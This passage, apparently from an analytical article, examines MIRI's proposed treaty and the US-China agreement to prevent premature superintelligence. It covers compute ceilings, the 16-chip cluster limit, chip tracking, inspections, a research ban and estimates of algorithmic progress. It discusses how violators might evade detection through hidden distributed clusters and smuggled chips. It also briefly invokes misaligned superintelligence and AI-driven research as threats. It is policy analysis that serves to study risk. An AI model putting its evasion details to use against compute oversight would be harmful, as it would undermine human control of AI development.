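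Article XII gives legal form to the airstrikes that Yudkowsky had called for in TIME and adds conditions he had not spelled out. A government that attacks would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, keep harm to civilians low where practical, and not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review each action afterwards and could recommend sanctions against a country that abused the article. No member would have to attack anybody, because Article I requires members only to assist reasonable measures against development in non-member states, or at least not to impede them. MIRI later confirmed this reading of the same duty in the November version.

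The presumption can produce harsh results. Suppose a country outside the treaty trains a translation system with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about half of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI does not consider dangerous. The members would treat the new system as an attempt at superintelligence, even if the country proved that it only wanted to translate documents. They would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, so they could not lawfully bomb the datacenter straight away.

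The legal basis for attacking such a country is also weak. The drafters appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States and lawyers dispute how far this covers action before an attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree not to regard a Protective Action as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. Any member could act on its own judgement and face review only afterwards, so a mistake might start a war before the council met.

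The draft treaty applies the same reasoning to withdrawal. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be the target of a Protective Action. Governments that signed would therefore give up the option of leaving to build what the treaty had forbidden, and some might refuse to sign for that reason.

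### What 16 chips can do

At their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 1.584 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second. They would take about 631,000 seconds, or just over a week, to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The table also shows the times at 40 per cent of that speed, which is more realistic.

| Size of run | 16 H100s at full speed | At 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (must report) | 7 days | 18 days |
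| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (post-training ceiling) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (training ceiling) | 2 years | 5 years |

The drafters reach 7.3 days and 2 years through a different calculation. They assume that an H100 runs at 8-bit precision, which doubles its speed, but achieves only half its rated speed, so the two factors cancel out.

The owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the reporting level in less than three weeks, and could use up the whole post-training allowance on an existing model in about six months. The cluster limit does not enforce the duty to report, so detection would depend on the owner's honesty or on an informant.

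To reach the training ceiling, a developer would have to run the same small cluster for years, and its chips would be out of date by the end. MIRI says a run this long would be unprecedented and "might be detected", but admits that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters this small.

A developer in a hurry would need 21 clusters of 16 chips, or 336 chips, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of rated speed. The chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. Clusters working on the same run would count as one large cluster, even in different cities, so the developer would be breaking the law, but the violation would be hard to detect. Slow connections between sites would have made distributed training very inefficient in the past, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that new training methods could let developers do frontier-scale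 training without a large datacenter. It recommends tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers.

The cluster limit thus puts a prohibited training run out of reach of anyone who obeys the chip rules, and forces anyone else to buy and hide hundreds of chips. It does little against a government that conceals a large datacenter, so the draft treaty relies on inspections to address that. The limit will also do less each year if training methods keep improving, which the treaty's research ban is meant to prevent.

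The drafters considered lowering the limit from 16 chips to eight. This would double every time in the table, but governments would have to find still smaller clusters, which the drafters already expect to be difficult with a limit of 16. They say the ISIA might nevertheless have to do so.

### Consumer graphics cards

On the book's website, the drafters reassured readers that the rules would hardly affect ordinary people, because AI chips such as the H100 are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. A reader objected that this figure compared the H100 with ordinary processors (CPUs), while people who do AI work at home use graphics cards, which are much closer to an H100.

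One of the passage's drafters replied and largely agreed, saying that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer cards was probably less than tenfold, and that some desktop cards sold for AI came within a factor of three. The drafter expected the treaty to cover those. But the drafter argued that the comparison with ordinary computers still mattered for judging the cost, because a ban on the best consumer cards would be "not so bad", while a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible. The drafters had left the exact definition of an AI chip to the treaty's technical staff.

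The cluster limit would rarely affect a private owner, but the rules on new chips could matter far more. Someone with cards a third as powerful as an H100 would need more than 48 of them to exceed the limit. Under Article VI, however, the ISIA would track every new AI chip until it was installed in a declared cluster, and would have to authorise every sale. If the technical staff classified a powerful gaming card as an AI chip, a literal reading of the article would bar shops from selling it for home use. The drafters do not seem to intend this, since they elsewhere ask only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and expect small numbers of chips to stay in private hands. A real treaty would need an exemption or a narrower definition of an AI chip.

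The drafters say that many of their numbers are best guesses and should be treated "only as guesses". They included the numbers to make the treaty text more concrete, though a real treaty might leave such details to later agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with inspections. Negotiators could change the figures of 16 chips or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without abandoning the plan, but they would still need a number low enough to be safe and high enough to enforce, and the drafters do not claim to know that one exists.

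## The November 2025 agreement led by the United States and China

Two months after the draft treaty appeared, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a longer, revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the fifteen articles, the limits on training and the cluster limit of 16 H100s, but puts the United States and China in charge. It also adds a staged path to the agreement and a detailed plan for finding existing chips. The team calls the text an agreement instead of a treaty, which one member described as a mostly rhetorical change.

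### Two governments in charge

The September draft had a council of 15 countries in which no member held a veto. The new Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, though it may admit others. It acts by consensus, so either country can block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) replaces the International Superintelligence Agency. It coordinates the inspections and proposes changes to the rules, and either council member can veto its decisions. Each country also uses its own intelligence services to check compliance, and the CTB must give both countries all the information it receives.

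Scher and colleagues think that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that neither would trust checks it had not made itself. They also think a small council can change the rules faster. Even amendments need only the council's consent, so the two countries could rewrite the terms for every other member. Scher and colleagues still expect nearly all other states to join, because the two countries are so influential and only members could obtain AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

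The veto weakens enforcement against the United States and China. Under the September text, a majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site. Under the new text, either country could block an inspection on its own territory, and neither could be found in violation without its consent. Each could still act on its own evidence under Article XII, which allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The agreement therefore relies on espionage and threats between the two countries, much as Hendrycks's deterrence proposal does. The main difference is that both would have declared their large clusters and accepted permanent inspection of them, so each would know far more about what the other was doing.

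The director-general can still tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but either country can now let the change lapse. The authors see an advantage in requiring consensus, since it stops one government from relaxing the rules under short-term pressure. However, a fixed ceiling becomes less effective as methods improve, so a government could relax it in practice by refusing to lower it.

### Six stages

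The authors do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
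3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. People build superintelligence safely.

A government that is not yet frightened could agree to the first two stages. But none of the first three stages stops anyone from training a larger model, and the authors give no dates for them. They also argue that governments should not wait, because nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous. With no retries, a misaligned superintelligence built during the second stage would leave nobody to carry out the other four. The early stages can, however, shorten the time governments need to impose a halt, which was the purpose of Bourgon's off switch.

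### Finding the chips

Verification begins with existing chips. Some other plans would track only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject a voluntary scheme, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Each country would require owners to report their clusters, then check the reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers. The authors think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so these records would not be enough. Officials could also interview datacenter technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. They could buy chips outright, including broken ones that somebody might repair, or offer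 cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers.

Other countries would need separate evidence that a government was not hiding chips. A datacenter with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines that supply it. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, so inspectors might visit them to make sure none had become a secret datacenter. Foreign inspectors could also check samples of the sales records, since even a classified project probably bought its chips from a company that kept accounts.

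The plan starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips:

| Clusters larger than | Registered by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest clusters in each row would come under monitoring at about the time they could reach the training ceiling, but larger ones could exceed it before then. A cluster of just under 10,000 chips could train until day 10 and use about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. In the next two rows, the maximum for an unregistered cluster is about the same or slightly lower. Since MIRI does not think a model like DeepSeek-R1 is dangerous, the gradual schedule sacrifices little safety as long as methods stay close to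 those of 2025.

The schedule conflicts with Article V of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. The plan allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips, so a country that followed it would breach Article V for most of that time.

### New chips and their use

As in the September proposal, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Scher and colleagues would also have them monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Two or three companies dominate the market, and the amount of this memory on a chip helps inspectors recognise it as an AI chip. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, to prevent any country from stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement.

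Once the chips are in place, inspectors would have to tell training from inference (running a finished model). The owner would declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors would check this with the methods from the September draft. The CTB could also restrict the numerical precision at which chips calculate. Eventually, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might let inspectors do much of this remotely. By one estimate the paper cites, robust versions would take two to five years to develop, and inspectors would need physical access until then.

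Military and intelligence datacenters might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the agreement easier for the great powers to accept, but the authors recognise that other countries might think it unfair.

It is harder to find out what a finished AI is being used for. If an AI could design better AI, somebody could move towards superintelligence without a prohibited training run, and inspectors would have to check what the AI was working on as well as what kind of calculation was running. Scher and colleagues thought the AIs of August 2025 were not obviously capable of designing better AI, so their verification scheme concentrates on training. They warn that checking inference will become harder and more expensive as AI improves, and may become impossible.

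The November text is stricter than the September one about training runs between the reporting level and the ceiling. Under the September text, a developer could start if the agency had not replied within 30 days. Under the new one, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors who found an unlisted method would have evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

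### Checking the research ban

To judge whether governments could enforce the ban on research, the authors estimate how many people they would have to watch. They count a total of 2,708 contributors named in publications on six leading AI models and infer that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

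American and Chinese officials would carry out the interviews, job tracking and audits that the September draft had assigned to the international agency. Governments could help researchers find other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists starting in 1994.

A researcher's own government could send an observer to the interview to prevent misconduct. But if that government was running the secret project, few researchers would expose it in front of one of its officials. The agreement therefore adds anonymous channels for whistleblowers to the earlier offer of asylum, and cancels secrecy clauses that would stop them from reporting violations. States could also pay whistleblowers, though the authors note that this might look like paying people to betray their countries.

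These measures would work best against a large project, where many people know enough to report it. The authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. After publication, a team member told a reader that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of the ban.

### From near-certainty to 10 per cent

Scher and colleagues also argue for a halt differently from Yudkowsky and Soares, who present extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Scher and colleagues cite this view, but add that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent. They argue that even this would justify a halt, since regulators take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They give some reasons to think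 alignment is hard, but do not try to defend their own view in full.

The figure of 10 per cent is a summary of opinions. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, so most gave a lower figure. The authors also cite Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent, but he was referring to something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which could fall short of extinction. Still, far more experts accept a figure near 10 per cent than MIRI's figure of over 90, so an argument that relies only on the lower figure can persuade more people.

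The agreement's preamble still reflects the older argument. It has governments declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". That wording expresses certainty, so a government that thought there was a 10 per cent chance of this would have to change it before signing.

The no-retries claim also has a smaller role in the new argument. In the book, it helps to explain why failure is so likely, since developers would have to succeed at their first attempt in an immature field. In the new argument, the probability comes from expert opinion, and the claim explains why 10 per cent is too high. A 10 per cent risk is easier to accept when people can learn from a failure, as they did from the Comet crashes. Scher and colleagues expect the harder alignment problems to appear only when "humanity would be unable to recover from failures", so on their view the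 10 per cent is a chance of permanent loss.

This supports a halt better than it supports a halt of several decades. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent thinks alignment will probably succeed, and might expect a few years of extra care to remove most of the danger. The authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and they would let world leaders end it earlier. One reader objected that they blur the difference between needing to halt for decades and possibly needing to. The objection is fair, because they list a halt of decades among the necessary parts of their plan, but their reasons show only that governments should prepare for one.

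The authors also seek support from people who do not fear misalignment, since a halt would hold back mass unemployment, misuse of AI and wars over it. They think humanity could probably survive these problems, so the no-retries claim does not strengthen the case for a halt here, and someone worried only about them might prefer a narrower remedy. Concentration of power is a partial exception, because most people might survive it but never get a chance to undo it. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, the authors expect that between one and ten people might control it and could make their rule permanent.

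### The conceded costs

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, expose sensitive information, and cost industry and investors money. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. They do not quantify any of the drawbacks.

The world would lose the benefits that only a more capable general AI would bring, since existing models and specialised systems would remain legal. The authors suggest that the US government could compensate owners for any chips it had to take.

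The American lead may be worth less than it seems. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under the agreement, the United States would give up that lead, but China would also have to stop.

Leaks are a greater concern for other countries. Developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for a medium-sized training run. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but the CTB would pass what it learned to the United States and China. A French company, for example, might have to reveal its methods to the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

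The authors admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise computing and monitor researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it may leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. They also argue that narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control would reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison is reasonable if a race would otherwise produce a controllable superintelligence. But governments would have the new powers from the day the agreement took effect, whether or not anyone was close to building a superintelligence, and a council of two governments is a weak form of multilateral control.

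### Assumptions behind the plan

Scher and colleagues think less demanding plans would fail. They think that no existing tests would reveal the danger early enough for governments to wait and pause later, and that once somebody has trained a dangerous AI, governments will have to control how people run it as well as what they train.

AI companies hope that AI could do the alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. The authors grant that this plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They share Barnett and Scher's worry that an AI able to do the research might be too dangerous to use, and they doubt that people could get useful work from a misaligned one.

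They do not expect better defences to be enough either. They point out that biological weapons are hard to stop, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be able to strike before the defences are ready.

Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter plan, in which governments would destroy the chips and close the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Their own plan keeps the chips because they want people to go on using existing AI and trust inspectors to notice violations. They acknowledge that this choice depends on advanced AI continuing to need a great deal of computing power.

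### Later history

MIRI's *The Coalition* (24 November 2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. A coalition against superintelligence would have to stop its own members and their companies, as well as the terrorists and rogue states that nonproliferation targets. MIRI argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some people find the promised wealth and power too tempting. It adds that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output at the peak, and expects a halt to cost far less.

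The comparison shows that hostile governments can cooperate when they are frightened enough. But in the Second World War the threat was an army that had already invaded. The alliance also lasted only a few years, whereas a halt might last for decades. With no retries, governments would have to form the coalition before superintelligence existed. MIRI concedes that the threat is not yet as clear as one from a hostile state. It imagines the coalition forming if either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has serious doubts about going ahead. That scenario is closer to the book's argument than to the argument from a 10 per cent risk.

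Some readers questioned whether the agreement would last or help. One reader preferred to continue development slowly under international control, and reported that such arrangements often broke down in wargames. They also thought a research ban would slow work on alignment, which benefits from more capable AI systems to study and use. A defender replied that safety researchers could ask the international body for more computing power. The text allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but either council member could veto them.

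A short summary of the agreement that MIRI published in May 2026 says the council would "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China. Its hardware comparison is more modest than the one on the book's website. It puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, and compares the limit of 16 to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Some universities would therefore be close to the limit, even if few private owners were.

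The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published a shorter version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) in its conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. The shorter version keeps the 10 per cent argument, the list of costs and the limits on training. It also cites a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. It leaves out the appendices, which contain the fifteen articles, the six stages and the plan for finding chips.

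## Why better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable AI. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* a year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years achieves as much as a run of *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP would have at the start. The most that either of MIRI's agreements normally allows is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a run of that size five years into the agreement would match one that takes 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

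Better methods also make violations cheaper. If methods improve threefold each year, an AI that takes a million-dollar training run at the ceiling today would cost about $37,000 to train in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more people could afford to break the rules, and they would need fewer chips. Because there are no retries, a single violation that led to a misaligned superintelligence would defeat the whole agreement.

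### Frontier and catch-up efficiency

Efficiency at the frontier is the gain in capability that better methods give the most advanced AIs for a given amount of compute. Catch-up efficiency is how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls after someone first reaches that capability.

Matching an existing capability is often easier than reaching it first, because developers already know that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Running an existing large model to write training text does not meet the draft treaty's definition of a training run, so the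 compute spent on the large model would not count towards the ceiling for the small one.

Catch-up efficiency determines how soon developers could reproduce today's largest models within the ceiling. It is a poor guide to when they could build a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists for them to copy. The first one would depend on efficiency at the frontier, which is harder to measure directly because researchers would have to know how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with it at the time.

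### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

MIRI's figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly reduction is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

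*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer models, combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It assumed that capability equals *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. It estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year (e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>).

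The estimate depends heavily on those three families, which contain only 12 models in total. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest figures are for catch-up. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) looked at models released from 2023 to 2025 and identified those that set a new record for the least training compute at each level of capability. He then fitted a line through the records at each level to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60-fold. His own estimate was 20-fold, with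 an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

The individual lines range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, partly because of when models happened to be released. The first model to reach one level was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The difference appears in the line as a week's progress, although nobody had improved the methods tenfold in that time. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thought a method that produced such a wide spread was unreliable. He also suspected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another disputed model, the median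 stayed at 16 times a year.

The largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 500 times the ceiling. If methods improve by a factor of *g* a year, a legal run could match those models after ln 500 / ln *g* years:

| Source | Improvement a year | Time to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 3.5 years |
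| Scher, median | 16 times | 2.2 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 1.5 years |

MIRI does not consider the models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, so closing this gap would not by itself be a catastrophe. Developers could then legally train models as capable as those of 2025, and further algorithmic improvement would let them train more capable ones under the same ceiling. If a superintelligence would need a thousand times more compute than the 2025 models with present methods, developers would need another 6.3 years to bring it under the ceiling if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 3.9 years if they improved sixfold. The catch-up rates should not be extrapolated this far, because they rely on larger models that already exist.

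DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, nearly four times the legal limit. Scher expected somebody to match its benchmark score within a year using 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and Shah expected 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Both figures are well below the limit, so if either forecast is right, developers could legally train an equally capable model within a year.

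Scher had helped to write MIRI's November agreement, which assumes threefold progress a year. His estimate a month later implies that the same limit would lose its effect much sooner. Epoch AI's guess falls between the two, at about tenfold a year when training after the first stage is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI also accepts a critic's argument that the threefold figure may be much too high or much too low, because the statistical model behind it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

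### Whether progress would continue under a ceiling

All these times depend on research continuing as before. A ceiling might slow that research if better methods work mainly in large training runs or if researchers need large runs to find them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, these innovations gave a gain of less than tenfold at small scale, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier statistics imply for 2012 to 2023. The paper also compared the transformer, the design behind present language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 8 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one.

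When extended to the computing budgets of 2023, the results of Gundlach and colleagues give a total gain of a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. On this account, much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions came from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

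They trained models of at most 29 million weights and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude to the training runs of 2023, which leaves a large gap in their evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in its historical data and found it negligible. Epoch AI finds the experiments suggestive but thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. One reason is that AIs improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, a kind of improvement that a limit on computing power would do little to stop.

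MIRI's own research points to the opposite conclusion from Gundlach's. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would still have been possible if nobody had been able to use more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

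The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributes. The half that survive a strict limit might include only minor ones. Yet the experiments on the transformer suggest that researchers can sometimes recognise a major innovation with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage growing in runs below 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's agreements require a report. A researcher could compare two new designs in the same way without breaking any compute limit. Other methods may be harder to spot, since some might do worse than existing ones until somebody tries them at large scale.

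A ceiling would therefore probably remove some of the measured progress, but nobody can rely on it to remove most of it, so MIRI also needs the research ban to prevent the remaining progress.

### Smaller clusters and longer answers

A developer would need 336 H100s, illegally networked across 21 sites, to reach the training ceiling in 90 days. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then within 2.8 years a single cluster of 16 chips could train an equally capable AI in the same 90 days. If they became 16 times as efficient each year, this would be possible within 1.1 years. The developer would still have to report the run, but would no longer need to network separate sites or own more chips than the law allows. Distributed training would then matter mainly to people trying to build a more powerful AI.

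Developers can also get more from an AI after training it, by letting it work through a problem at length before it answers. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost much more to run. Shah pointed out that training compute used to be a good measure of what a capability costs, and that reasoning models weaken that connection. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, surpassed the company's older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote much more text in reaching its answers.

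A limit on training FLOP does not cover the compute a model uses to answer questions. MIRI's separate, lower limit on post-training would restrict the training that makes a model reason well, but the draft treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts, so people could keep finding better ways to use the old models. The cluster limit would allow this on a large scale only with inspectors present, and the inspectors would then have the harder task of judging what an AI was working on.

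### AI systems doing the research

The estimates above cover a period when people did most of the research. If AIs find better methods, and those methods produce AIs that are better at research, progress could speed up without more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), works out how strong this loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of training compute. This requires each 1 per cent rise in efficiency to speed up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 per cent, including the help from the more capable AIs it makes possible. Below that level, progress with fixed inputs gradually slows.

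A ceiling holds training compute fixed, so the condition bears directly on MIRI's plan. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built with the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the figure at about 9 per cent since companies introduced AIs that write and test code by themselves. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, but they think it has been growing stronger and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

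The 9 per cent is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and companies publish little of the data needed to check it. Cunningham and colleagues also describe several ways in which an acceleration could stall. AIs may speed up only some parts of the work, so that the slower parts limit the overall pace. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Researchers may also need chips to test the ideas that AIs propose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. MIRI's agreements would restrict such experiments too.

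Epoch AI also expects a shortage of compute to hold back automated research. The article still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that methods will improve 100,000-fold in one year once AIs do the research. At that pace, the 500-fold gap would close in less than seven months.

Automated research would also make the research ban harder to enforce. A few people with many capable AIs could do the work of a large team, so there would be fewer researchers to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AIs could do this work. Even the 9 per cent figure means AIs were already helping with research by September 2026, so a government that starts negotiating later will have to control the existing AIs as well as the researchers.

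### A falling ceiling and restricted research

MIRI's two main answers to better algorithms are to lower the ceiling as they improve and to restrict the research that improves them. To keep the most capable legal AI from improving, governments would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the ceiling would fall from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the reporting level of 10<sup>22</sup> in 4.2 years. If they became 16 times as efficient each year, this would take 20 months.

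Governments would also have to know how fast methods were improving. If they lowered the ceiling threefold a year while methods improved 16-fold, the effective computing power of legal runs would still grow more than fivefold each year, and the 500-fold gap would close in 3.7 years. A research ban makes the rate of improvement harder to estimate, because the published models and papers people use to track it would largely disappear. The governing body would probably have to run its own experiments, which could uncover the methods it wanted to suppress.

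The November agreement partly avoids this problem by allowing runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to use only approved methods. A new discovery would not help developers who followed that rule, but it could still help those whose runs were too small to need approval. These smaller runs are limited to a fifty-thousandth of the compute of the largest models of 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year, runs of that size could match those models after 9.8 years. At 16-fold a year, they could do so after 3.9 years. The approved list therefore gives governments more time to react, provided that developers above the reporting level do report.

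Scher and colleagues give three reasons for also restricting research. Steady progress would make the clusters that inspectors have to find three times smaller every year. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the average rate. After another jump of that size, 47 hidden chips could do the work of 336, perhaps with no warning. Finally, a kind of AI different from present systems might need far less compute, and a FLOP limit would then offer little protection.

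The ban would have to be very effective to make the ceiling last as long as MIRI thinks it may be needed. Yudkowsky thought alignment might take 30 years. To keep the 500-fold gap from closing in that time under a fixed ceiling, governments would have to slow research to about a fifth of its former pace if algorithms had been improving threefold a year, and to about a thirteenth if 16-fold. If governments also lowered the ceiling over time, the ban wouldn't have to slow research as much, and the ceiling could fall more slowly than it would have to without a ban. Neither measure is likely to be enough alone. No government has tried to stop AI research in this way, so any estimate of how much a ban would slow it is a guess.

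A partial ban could also greatly slow average progress by keeping most researchers and companies away from the subject, but one leaked discovery could spread quickly because copying a method takes almost no effort. Governments that learned of the leak could lower the ceiling in an emergency, but they would have no reason to do so if the discovery stayed within a secret project.

The ban on research would also hinder scientists well outside the companies that build frontier models. The draft treaty counts network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting data and ways of dividing work between chips among the methods used to create such models. Researchers in medicine or climate science use many of the same methods, and a better training algorithm for reading X-rays might also produce a better language model. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally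 a bad idea". They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that within AI it may have to be somewhat broad. Their exemptions for narrow uses would do more to protect a hospital that wants to train a model with known methods than to protect a scientist who wants to invent a new method.

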